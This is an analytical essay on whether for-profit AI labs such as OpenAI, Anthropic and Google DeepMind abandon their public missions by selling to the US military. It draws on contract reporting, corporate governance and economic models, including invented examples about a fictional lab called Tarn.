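# Would a for-profit lab that builds AGI for the military abandon its public mission?

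## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several companies say they are building it for the benefit of everyone, and most of them now sell their models to the United States military. People in the field call them frontier labs because they train the most capable general models. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had terms with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems. Anthropic was not among them. It had asked for a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully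 autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, labelled the company a supply-chain risk (a finding that keeps its products out of defence systems), and is still fighting it in court. People disagree about whether such military work betrays what the labs promised.

Some of that disagreement is only about words. "Military-grade AGI" and "abandon" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

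### "Military-grade AGI"

The phrase "AGI for the military" has no standard definition. In its mildest sense, it means a general model whose customers include the military. CDAO describes its buying policy as "commercial-first". It gives military commands access to recent commercial models for general use and embeds models in the Pentagon's own data platforms. An officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a supply report is using it much as a civilian office worker would.

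With a military-tuned model, the lab goes a step further and adapts a version for defence users, often so that it refuses fewer requests. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists among the models' advantages that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Intelligence analysts need a model that will work with secret documents, but a lab can reduce refusals much further than that requires.

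The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) draws on documents released through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They include a contract text that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected this wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI, but neither side has produced the final text, and the government blacked out the matching passage in the later agreement for classified networks. The documents are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusal rates, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former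 OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". Her reading is an informed guess, because the documents do not list the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

In its strongest sense, military-grade AGI is a working part of a weapon. The extreme case is a fully autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anthropic's stated objection to these weapons is narrow. As Harris and Cho quote it, the company does not think today's models "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", so better models could remove the objection. A system that ranks targets for an officer to approve falls just short of full autonomy because a person still decides, even if in a few seconds.

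OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Charter's definition is based on paid work and has little to do with military skill. A system could do most office jobs better than people and still be a poor judge of a battlefield, and a superb controller for a swarm of drones might be useless at everything else and so not count as AGI. The words "highly autonomous" matter more for military use, because a system that meets this definition must be able to work for long stretches without supervision, which is the property that people worry about in a weapon.

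The 2025 awards were for frontier AI, and CDAO's announcement does not mention AGI. The record therefore shows how labs behave when they sell weaker systems, and any claim about AGI is an extrapolation from it.

### What the labs promised

A public mission is a lab's stated commitment to put society's benefit ahead of profit. A lab may place it in a charter, its legal purpose or published principles, and the choice affects how easily the lab can change the mission later.

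OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and its Charter sets out four principles for doing so. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Under "long-term safety", it expresses concern about a competitive race that leaves no time for precautions, and promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Under "technical leadership", it commits to staying at the cutting edge because it believes advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Under "cooperative orientation", it commits to working with other institutions to create a global community that addresses AGI's problems together.

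Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, states that the company's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* states that the company's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and its About page describes AI "and ultimately artificial general intelligence" as a force that could transform the world.

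Neither OpenAI's mission statement nor Anthropic's mentions military use, and neither does the rest of OpenAI's Charter. Anthropic's company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, mentions the armed forces once, as a former employer of some of the staff. Critics and defenders of a defence contract therefore have no clause to cite that forbids or permits it.

The OpenAI Charter comes closest to a rule where it commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power." A missile strike harms some people, and its supporters will argue that it protects more. Concentration of power seems easier to judge, because an army with a large lead in AI plainly gains power over everybody else. But the answer then depends on whether the army's gain is undue, and the Charter does not define "unduly."

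Failing at a mission is also different from abandoning one. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) mocks the company for using the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its prospectus while warning investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve that purpose. The warning is fair to criticize, but a lab that tries honestly and falls short has not given up its mission.

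### Companies with a public purpose

In an ordinary company, directors work mainly for the shareholders' financial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a wider duty. In its filing, Anthropic describes that duty as balancing the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. This duty doesn't require directors to put the public purpose first. A director who votes for a defence contract can cite the revenue, the soldiers the contract protects and the good of humanity, and may sincerely believe that the decision balances all three interests. OpenAI is a partial exception because its directors must put the mission above shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions, as critics of its restructuring acknowledge in Not For Private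 Gain's *November update*. It is far from obvious whether approving a targeting contract counts as such a decision.

A nonprofit can control a company without owning most of it if it has the right to choose the directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company, OpenAI Group, when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft held slightly more, about 27%, but only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, and it can replace them at any time. In principle, it could dismiss a board that signed a contract it opposed, although nearly all of the Foundation's own directors initially sat on that board too. Anthropic gives a comparable right over a majority of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, a conventional company, and has neither arrangement.

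### Four ways to abandon a mission

The plainest way for a lab to abandon its public mission is to rewrite it. Anthropic has rewritten its mission once, without any visible connection to defence. Willison (2026), a software developer who read the company's incorporation papers, found that in 2021 it promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later versions the phrase became "for the long term benefit of humanity". It is debatable whether the change loosened the commitment, but it shows that a lab can change the words of its legal purpose with very few people noticing.

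More often a lab keeps its mission sentence and reinterprets it. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new set of operating principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He repeated that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but added that OpenAI must "be prepared to update our positions as we learn more" and would be open about when and why its principles changed. The German technology site heise online reported this under the headline *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), though the mission sentence had not changed. It is defensible to say either that the mission was redefined or that it stayed the same. Reinterpretation can be honest learning or a slow retreat, which is what people usually mean by "mission drift", and the two may look the same from outside for years.

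A lab can also breach its mission by acting against it without changing its text. This charge is the most serious and the hardest to prove, because proof depends on agreement about what the mission requires and knowledge of what the military did with the model. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, repeats an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Even if the report is right, people will disagree about whether the operation served the long-term benefit of humanity, roughly as they disagree about the operation itself.

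Finally, a lab can lose the power to refuse, even if it still believes in its mission and is right about what the mission forbids. It might sign that power away through an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits. It might come to depend on the revenue, or a government might compel it. OpenAI claims to have secured red lines on autonomous killing and on spying against Americans, but The Intercept thinks the agreement's wording leaves room for any use the government considers legal. If The Intercept is right, OpenAI lost some of its power to refuse in February 2026, whatever it intended.

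An invented example helps keep these apart. Tarn is a PBC whose charter commits it to build AGI for the benefit of humanity. It first signs a logistics contract, under which its model plans deliveries of fuel and spare parts to army bases. A year later it signs a targeting contract, under which the model ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike.

| Has Tarn abandoned its mission by... | Logistics contract | Targeting contract |
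|---|---|---|
| rewriting it? | No. The charter never excluded armies. | No, for the same reason. |
| reinterpreting it? | Barely. Tarn can treat the army like any large haulage customer. | Yes. Tarn now has to argue that helping one side strike another benefits humanity. |
| breaching it? | Only if any help to an army counts as harm. | Unclear. It depends on whom the strikes kill, how often the model errs, and whether Tarn's new argument is sound. |
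| losing the power to refuse? | Yes, if the contract has an "all lawful uses" clause. | Yes, if Tarn cannot decline particular uses or leave. |

Reinterpretation and breach start with the targeting contract, but Tarn can lose the power to refuse earlier. If it accepts an "all lawful uses" clause to win the logistics work, the army could later use the same model for targeting without a second contract or a vote by Tarn's board. The harmless-looking logistics contract would then be the decisive one. Alternatively, Tarn could sign the targeting contract, keep a right to withdraw and use it after the first bad strike, which would leave it with more control than it had under the logistics deal.

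Motive is a separate question. Tarn might sign for the money, out of conviction, or because an official threatened it. Only signing for the money would show that commercial control had turned it away from its mission.

Views on the real labs fall into roughly three camps. Critics of the contracts hold that a company that has to earn a return will put military customers ahead of its mission, sale by sale. Defenders hold that equipping democracies is part of the mission. They can cite OpenAI's wish that "democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI", or Anthropic's commitment to work with free societies against surveillance states, which Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The Pentagon and its supporters hold that governments, not labs, should set the limits. For that reason the Pentagon insists on models for "all lawful purposes", as *DOD poised to move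 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports.

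## The case that profit would turn a lab from its mission to military work

The critics of the contracts have different complaints. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that the labs judge the risks of their own products. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, objects that the labs' engineers work so closely with the armed forces. Some of the labs' own staff object to particular terms. Their complaints fit together into one argument about incentives:

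1. A frontier lab needs capital on a scale that only large investors and states can supply.
2. Military customers pay, and the governments behind them can also do a lab favours.
3. A lab can measure its revenue, but it can hardly measure progress on its mission.
4. Rivals will take any work that the lab refuses.
5. The lab's limits therefore give way, one step at a time.

A lab can turn from its public mission to military work without anyone being a hypocrite. A sales director, an investor and a chief executive can each make a sensible decision, and together those decisions can lead to an outcome that none of them would have chosen at the start.

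### Capital and favours

The socialist magazine Jacobin (2025) argues that OpenAI spends far more than it earns and is courting the US military to "plug its financial hole". A company that depends on investors has to keep persuading them that it will one day pay them back. A government customer with a very large budget makes that easier to believe, even before it has paid much.

The 2025 awards were worth at most $200 million each, while Jacobin itself puts OpenAI's spending in the billions. The fee alone is a weak motive, so the argument depends on either much bigger contracts later or some benefit besides the fee.

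Khlaaf thinks there is such a benefit. In a comment published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, she says that talk of an AI arms race with China drives policies "designed to boost the tech industry". She says it also helps companies avoid scrutiny of military uses while "winning government favors". A lab might want favours such as quick permits for data centres or light regulation. But her comment describes a motive, and proving the benefit would require a case in which a lab got something because it had sold to the military.

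There is better evidence that AI labs and the military are close. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the US Army has appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and the data company Palantir to a new unit called Detachment 201. But the center worries that national security increasingly depends on these companies' business decisions. If the state needs the labs this much, a lab has less reason to seek the state's goodwill.

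Profit can also favour refusing military work. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues that Anthropic's public stand against the Pentagon was "quite possibly worth the cost of the lost contracts", and that taking over the same contracts could be a trap for OpenAI. Refusal can also attract customers and recruits who dislike military AI. This is a good objection to the idea that commercial pressure always pushes labs towards military work, but it offers little reassurance that a lab will keep to its mission. The same essay calls Anthropic's stand "primarily posturing", and a lab that limits military work because doing so is profitable will keep the limit only while that remains true.

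### What the lab can count

Even in a lab with plenty of money, profit would draw attention away from the mission. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use the example of schoolteachers. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will work harder, but they will teach what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer and a worker who divides attention between two tasks. The worker cares only about total effort and will willingly do a certain amount for a fixed wage. The employer can measure only one of the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

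An invented example shows why. The head of defence sales at Tarn, the lab with the logistics and targeting contracts, is happy to work 10 hours a day for a salary. She can spend each hour on sales or on care, such as checking what the army does with the model, but Tarn can count only the hours she spends on sales. In this example, the value of her day is the hours of sales multiplied by the hours of care.

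| Pay | Hours of sales | Hours of care | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, with an instruction to split the day evenly | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Salary plus a small commission on sales | 11 | 0 | 0 |

She works an extra hour because of the commission, but the commission defeats the whole purpose of the work. An hour of care now costs her an hour's commission, so she spends no time on it.

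That result is extreme because the example treats care as essential and the hours as perfectly interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also solve a milder case, in which the worker does some of the unmeasured task out of her own motivation. If the employer can measure sales exactly, the best commission for an hour of sales is:

*value of an extra hour of sales − (value of an hour of care × hours of care that the extra hour displaces)*

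Suppose an hour of sales is worth $100, an hour of care is worth $80, and each extra hour of sales displaces half an hour of care. The best commission is then $100 minus the $40 of lost care, or $60. If an hour of care is worth $250 instead, the lost care is worth $125, so the best commission is −$25 and Tarn should pay her less the more she sells.

The best objection to the argument also comes from the formula. Sometimes an hour of sales makes care easier instead of crowding it out. The term in brackets then turns negative, and the commission should be higher than $100. Military sales could work like this. An army doesn't want a model that misreads a map, so a lab that tests its model carefully may sell more of it.

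However, this only works for faults that hurt the customer. A buyer who uses an accurate surveillance tool to spy on people who should not be watched has no reason to complain about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an independent sales agent will spend no time on work that benefits only the manufacturer. The public is in the manufacturer's position, because much of what a lab's mission promises goes to people who never pay the lab.

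They suggest that an employer weaken the bonus, give the two tasks to different people, or restrict what the worker may do. Tarn could, and probably should, pay a separate team a flat salary to vet military uses. But these remedies require an employer who sets the terms, and nobody sets them for the lab as a whole. Its income would still depend on its sales, however it paid its staff.

### Who measures the mission

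If the lab cannot easily measure its mission, somebody else might measure it instead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces a precedent in nuclear engineering to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later devised early methods of risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He also held that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and let others decide what level is acceptable.

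AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the labs have filled the gap with their own definitions, and they call this practice "safety revisionism". Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", which have strict meanings in engineering, now cover looser exercises that outsiders can't verify. In an interview with Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf said that the companies are "reinventing safety". She said engineers used to ask whether a system was accurate and fit for its purpose, while the labs ask whether it is autonomous or has intentions.

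The Pentagon's contracts give her some support. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, in which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to supply "risk forecasting" exercises. The labs therefore help tell the Pentagon which dangers to worry about while also selling to it. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest. She also said that the labs have so far focused their forecasts on risks that suit them, such as an arms race.

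In her view, a lab's mission helps bring in revenue, rather than being pushed aside by it as the usual account holds, because warnings about existential danger and a race with China make the case for buying the labs' models quickly. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, criticizes debate about autonomous weapons for not testing specific claims about whether AI systems are fit for military use. If she is right, a lab could turn to military work while keeping its mission statement and regularly invoking it.

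But Starr's example also counts against her side. If nuclear engineers could put a number on acceptable risk, somebody could set an acceptable error rate for a targeting model. Parts of "benefit humanity" can be made precise, even though the whole phrase will stay vague. The mission is therefore hard to measure partly by choice. A buyer or a legislature could choose to set such standards, but the lab has little reason to volunteer them.

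### How scruples disappear in a sale

If enough of the owners care about the mission, they might rein in the managers. But Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, show how a company can lose its scruples even when most of its shareholders share them, a process they call "amoral drift".

They assume that shareholders care about the harm a company does, but only when they feel responsible for the decision. In their example, a company can make $100 of profit cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. The clean choice is better for society, because the dirty one is worth only $90 after subtracting the damage. In our case, the company is Tarn and the dirty choice is the targeting contract.

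A bidder who cares only about money sees that Tarn is worth $100 as it is and $150 with the contract. Suppose he offers $120 for the whole company and will buy any shares he is offered, whether or not he wins control. He adds that if he does win, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price equivalent to $110. Each shareholder now faces this choice, in prices for the whole company:

| | Sell | Keep |
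|---|---|---|
| The bid fails | Receive $120, and buy back at $100 if you like | Hold shares worth $100 |
| The bid succeeds | Receive $120 | Receive $110 |

Selling is better in both rows. A shareholder with a tiny stake also knows that her decision will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she barely feels responsible for what the bidder does next. Everybody reasons this way, so the bid succeeds. The bidder signs the targeting contract and makes a profit of about $30, although most of the shareholders who sold to him may have hated the idea.

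A vote could end differently, because a vote matters only if it is decisive, and a shareholder who imagines casting the decisive vote has to take responsibility for the result. Hart and Zingales give each shareholder a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, for how much she counts harm to others against her own money. She votes to refuse the contract if

100 > 150 − 60λ, which means λ > 5/6.

A shareholder with a λ of 0.9 values the contract at $150 − $54 = $96 and turns it down, though she would still have sold her shares to the bidder. If people like her hold more than half the votes, Tarn stays clean. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* points out that asking shareholders has no downside, because if they care only about profit, they will vote down the proposal to stay clean.

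A buyer with a conscience would lose money by taking over a dirty company to clean it up. He would have to pay $150 for it and would then own a company that made $100. He might be glad if somebody cleaned it up, but he would rather somebody else lost the $50. Left alone, the market for companies therefore pushes them toward dirty work.

As an account of hostile bids, this argument applies little to real labs. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law now makes it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and that common takeover defences in effect require a vote. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust can choose most of Anthropic's, so a bidder who bought the ordinary shares would still not control either board.

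They think many directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, and that this belief can let the drift persist in a less visible form. The small shareholder's reasoning may also apply to a funding round. Each investor can tell itself that its own cheque decides nothing, while the lab's managers infer from all the cheques together what their investors expect.

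One weakness of the model is its assumption about how shareholders think. Some owners do ask, in the spirit of Kant, what would happen if everyone sold. Those who reason this way and have a λ above 1/3 would refuse the $120 offer, because the $20 gain would not outweigh their share of the guilt.

The vote is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because shareholders disagree about the harm. One who puts the damage at $200 instead of $60 will refuse the targeting contract even if her λ is only just over 1/4. One who believes the contract saves lives sees no damage and will vote for it however moral she is, so a lab's owners could in good conscience vote to arm the military.

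### If one lab refuses

Even if a lab's managers, staff and owners all wanted to refuse, the Pentagon could go elsewhere. When its talks with Anthropic broke down, Emil Michael, the defence under-secretary for research and engineering, contacted OpenAI and reached a deal. He also brought xAI into classified work and sought to bring in Google, as Fortune (2026) reports. "I want all of them," he said, on "the same exact terms". Employees of OpenAI and Google had anticipated this, writing in an open letter that Fortune (2026) quoted in late February that the Pentagon was trying to get their employers "to agree to what Anthropic has refused". If every company had refused, the Pentagon could still have used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It has already deployed dozens of them, according to Schneier on Security.

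Economic theory is unclear on whether competition drives out good behaviour. Hart and Zingales show that fierce competition can make it cheaper for a firm to act on its scruples. Suppose a careless supplier can produce a unit for $4 and a careful one for $6, each can make 10 units, and carelessness does $30 of damage.

| Market price | Careless profit | Careful profit | Cost of being careful | λ needed to choose it |
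|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $40 | $20 | $20 | 2/3 |
| $5 | $10 | $0 (the careful firm closes) | $10 | 1/3 |

At the lower price there is less profit to give up, so even a shareholder with weaker moral concerns would give it up. But the careful firm acts on those concerns by going out of business. Managers and staff may care more about the firm's survival than the shareholders in this example do, and a lab that believes it must stay at the cutting edge to influence AI will care a great deal about surviving.

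The example also assumes many suppliers, but only a handful of labs can build frontier models. With two competitors, a careful firm with higher costs may lose the whole market to a careless one, which then does the damage anyway, perhaps on a larger scale. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it if you didn't. A lab that thinks it is acceptable can justify taking almost any contract, and its rivals can use the same reasoning.

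A lab that refuses a contract may still affect the terms the winner gets. OpenAI says its contract includes the same red lines that Anthropic had demanded, according to The Decoder (2026). If so, Anthropic lost the contract, but the Pentagon accepted limits it had demanded. Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years, is more doubtful. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she asks whether the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's red lines or OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's. Michael said he wanted several suppliers for "redundancy", so a lab can't expect to win all the work by giving in, but he can do without any one lab that refuses.

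### How the limits give way

Staff turnover can make a lab more willing to do military work even if no one there changes their mind. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned over the Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human approval "deserved more deliberation than they got". When people like her leave, those who remain are on average more comfortable with military work. OpenAI has also hired more than a dozen people with national security backgrounds, by Jacobin's count, and they are presumably open to working with the Pentagon.

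This mechanism is real, but one resignation is weak evidence that it is strong. Former officials may also know more about the laws of war than the researchers they join, and may spot a bad contract sooner.

Daily work with the military adds to the effect. Under contracts that The Intercept obtained, the labs and the Pentagon exchange briefings and expertise, and refine the models together for fields including intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems". A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers who can work inside combatant commands. Goodfriend told The Intercept that engineers are "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing".

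A lab's limits are harder to defend once soldiers rely on its model, because an official can then describe a term in a contract as a danger to those soldiers. Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, in part because its rivals had been slower to send engineers to work with customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that agreement would stop the company from "jeopardizing critical military operations".

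OpenAI's recent history fits this pattern. According to an interview introduction that the AI Now Institute reproduces, OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, then made a deal with the weapons maker Anduril, and signed its Pentagon contract in June 2025. Each step made the next seem like a smaller change. But a company that had come to believe in arming democracies could have taken the same steps, so the sequence doesn't show that money was the cause.

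Anthropic is the best counterexample. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons "have never been included in our contracts", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The company sold to the military for months and became embedded there, but it gave up the contract rather than allow those two uses. One lab's refusal doesn't show that the financial pressure is weak, but it does show that a lab can do military work without dropping every restriction.

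Goodfriend writes that Anthropic and OpenAI proclaimed firm red lines long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems", which she says "casts some doubt on the supposed contractual limits". This is stronger evidence that the companies are close to the military than that they broke promises, because an autonomous system need not be a weapon and could be, for example, a drone that carries blood to a field hospital. However, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI contract that The Intercept obtained, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce the company's red lines.

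In a statement on the dispute, Khlaaf argues that attention to a company's "so-called 'red lines'" hides a worse problem: generative AI often makes things up. She also told Democracy Now! that a system that advises a human differs little in practice from a fully autonomous weapon, because people under pressure tend to approve whatever the machine recommends. She put the accuracy of these systems at 30 to 60%. Her argument about human approval does not depend on that figure, which is hard to interpret without knowing the task, since accuracy at translating an intercepted call is a poor guide to accuracy at recognising a tank.

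A lab also can't enforce limits on its tools without knowing how its customer uses them. The Intercept reports that a US airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know.

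## The case that arming democracies is part of the mission

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He gives this as the reason Anthropic offered its models to the Department of War (the Pentagon), and does not present defence work as a compromise. OpenAI (2024) described support for American and allied efforts as "essential to our mission". On this view, AI will benefit most people only if free countries are strong enough to set the terms for its introduction, so a lab that refused a defence contract could be betraying its mission rather than protecting it.

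Amodei makes the most developed version of this case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, builds larger models quickly and keeps advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to apply pressure through military superiority and to reward countries that support it with a share of AI's benefits. The reward would work somewhat like Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the contest. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he says Anthropic supplies intelligence and defence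 agencies because of the need to resist autocracies.

### What has to be true

The argument depends on four premises: advanced AI will determine the balance of military power, rivals will build it regardless, democracies use force under law, and if a careful lab abstains, careless ones will do the work instead.

Amodei expects AI to soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines 100 million of these geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. The leading country might also pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter the leading country, since its AI might locate submarines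 or attack the satellites that detect launches.

All of this is speculation, as he partly admits. There is better evidence for a weaker premise, that AI gives an army a useful advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But a useful advantage justifies only ordinary procurement, and the argument that the sale matters to humanity's future needs the stronger premise.

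Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies all stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". They might well try, but Anthropic's own paper suggests that democracies can slow them down. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and argues that tighter export controls could help secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The better those controls work, the less urgent it is to sell models to the Pentagon. But Anthropic argues that having better models is not enough, because China could make up for slightly worse ones by adopting them faster.

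In its principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledges that protecting people can involve force and intrusions on privacy. It leaves decisions about both to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law.

Events give the last premise some support, since OpenAI and xAI took on classified work when Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI also said in 2024 that it wanted to help set norms for military AI, which is easier for a supplier than for a lab that stays out. But a careful lab makes a difference only if it keeps its limits both while bidding for the contract and after winning it, because without them the military would get much the same product from any supplier.

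### Where its supporters part

Amodei would use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors he fears most, behind the Chinese Communist Party. He compares democracies to an immune system, which defends the body but can also attack it.

In January 2026 he named two "bright red lines", domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. A month later he refused the Pentagon two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He rejects the surveillance on principle, however well it might work, but his refusal to supply autonomous weapons is provisional. He thinks they may prove critical to defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. In June he proposed a ban on their domestic use, while accepting that there is a legitimate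 case for using them against foreign adversaries.

He claims no veto over individual operations. Anthropic, he says, has never objected to one, and he thinks those decisions belong to the military.

Google's leaders make a more modest case. As Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, wrote in a post that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights (reproduced in Common Dreams, 2025). In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited", and gave defence against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks as his example. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

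Hassabis also said that many AI models were now commodities, with Chinese and open-source versions widely available. This fits poorly with the idea that Google has a duty to help democracies because it is uniquely suited to do so, since a democracy can easily replace a supplier of commodities. Google may have rare skills in biology, but those would justify little beyond work on biodefence.

In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of their book, Palantir chief executive Alex Karp and Zamiska claim that Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible", and that its engineers therefore have an obligation to take part in the nation's defence. According to Fortune (2026), they complain that these engineers have spent decades on apps and social media while neglecting the defence industry.

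The duty Karp describes is to a nation, so it would apply to a lab even if the work did nothing for the rest of humanity. It also seems to give a company little say over which military requests to meet, since a debtor doesn't normally tell the lender how to spend the money. DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that critics saw "techno-fascism" in the manifesto, while Drezner, in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, found some of its points "perfectly anodyne" out of context. The idea of a debt is fairly anodyne too, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to build weapons. An engineer could repay her country by paying taxes or improving its hospitals, and she could owe her country something without owing it to the current government.

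### Could it justify any contract?

OpenAI has used the democratic argument to support very different rules, so something else must determine where it sets the limits. In October 2024 its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Its July 2026 principles don't categorically exclude offensive operations, and they allow work on targeting, subject to "heightened scrutiny".

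Most general principles have this weakness, and OpenAI also has more specific ones. It rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". That standard doesn't require people to approve every action a system takes. They can instead set limits in advance, such as the type of target, the area and the duration.

OpenAI's rules about which governments can be customers are less definite. It says that some important American allies may not fit a "democracy-based framework", and that for them "strategic alignment may matter", though it should not settle the question alone. A government that is not a democracy could therefore qualify partly because it is useful to democracies. OpenAI would also consider the government's human rights record and the oversight it allows. The company expects its decisions to form a kind of case law, but promises to share the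 precedents only within the company, so outsiders may never learn whether the principles have stopped a sale.

Amodei's rule is tighter because it at least specifies what a democracy must not become, but it still leaves hard cases. For example, an AI that advises on strategy would help a leader seize power in much the same way as it would help a democracy defend itself.

### The arms race

A coalition that seeks military superiority gives its rivals a reason to hurry. In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay against the entente strategy, the physicist Max Tegmark warns that if the United States fights China in a race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". Hassabis shares some of this concern, and told Axios in 2025 that cooperation on AI has to be international because otherwise nations will compete.

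Anthropic replies that the danger comes from a close race. If testing a new model for safety takes four months, a lab with a three-month lead would fall behind by running the tests, while a lab with an 18-month lead would still be 14 months ahead. This argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety work and the rival not speeding up in response. Anthropic also describes the competition as having no finish line, in which case the leader may never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

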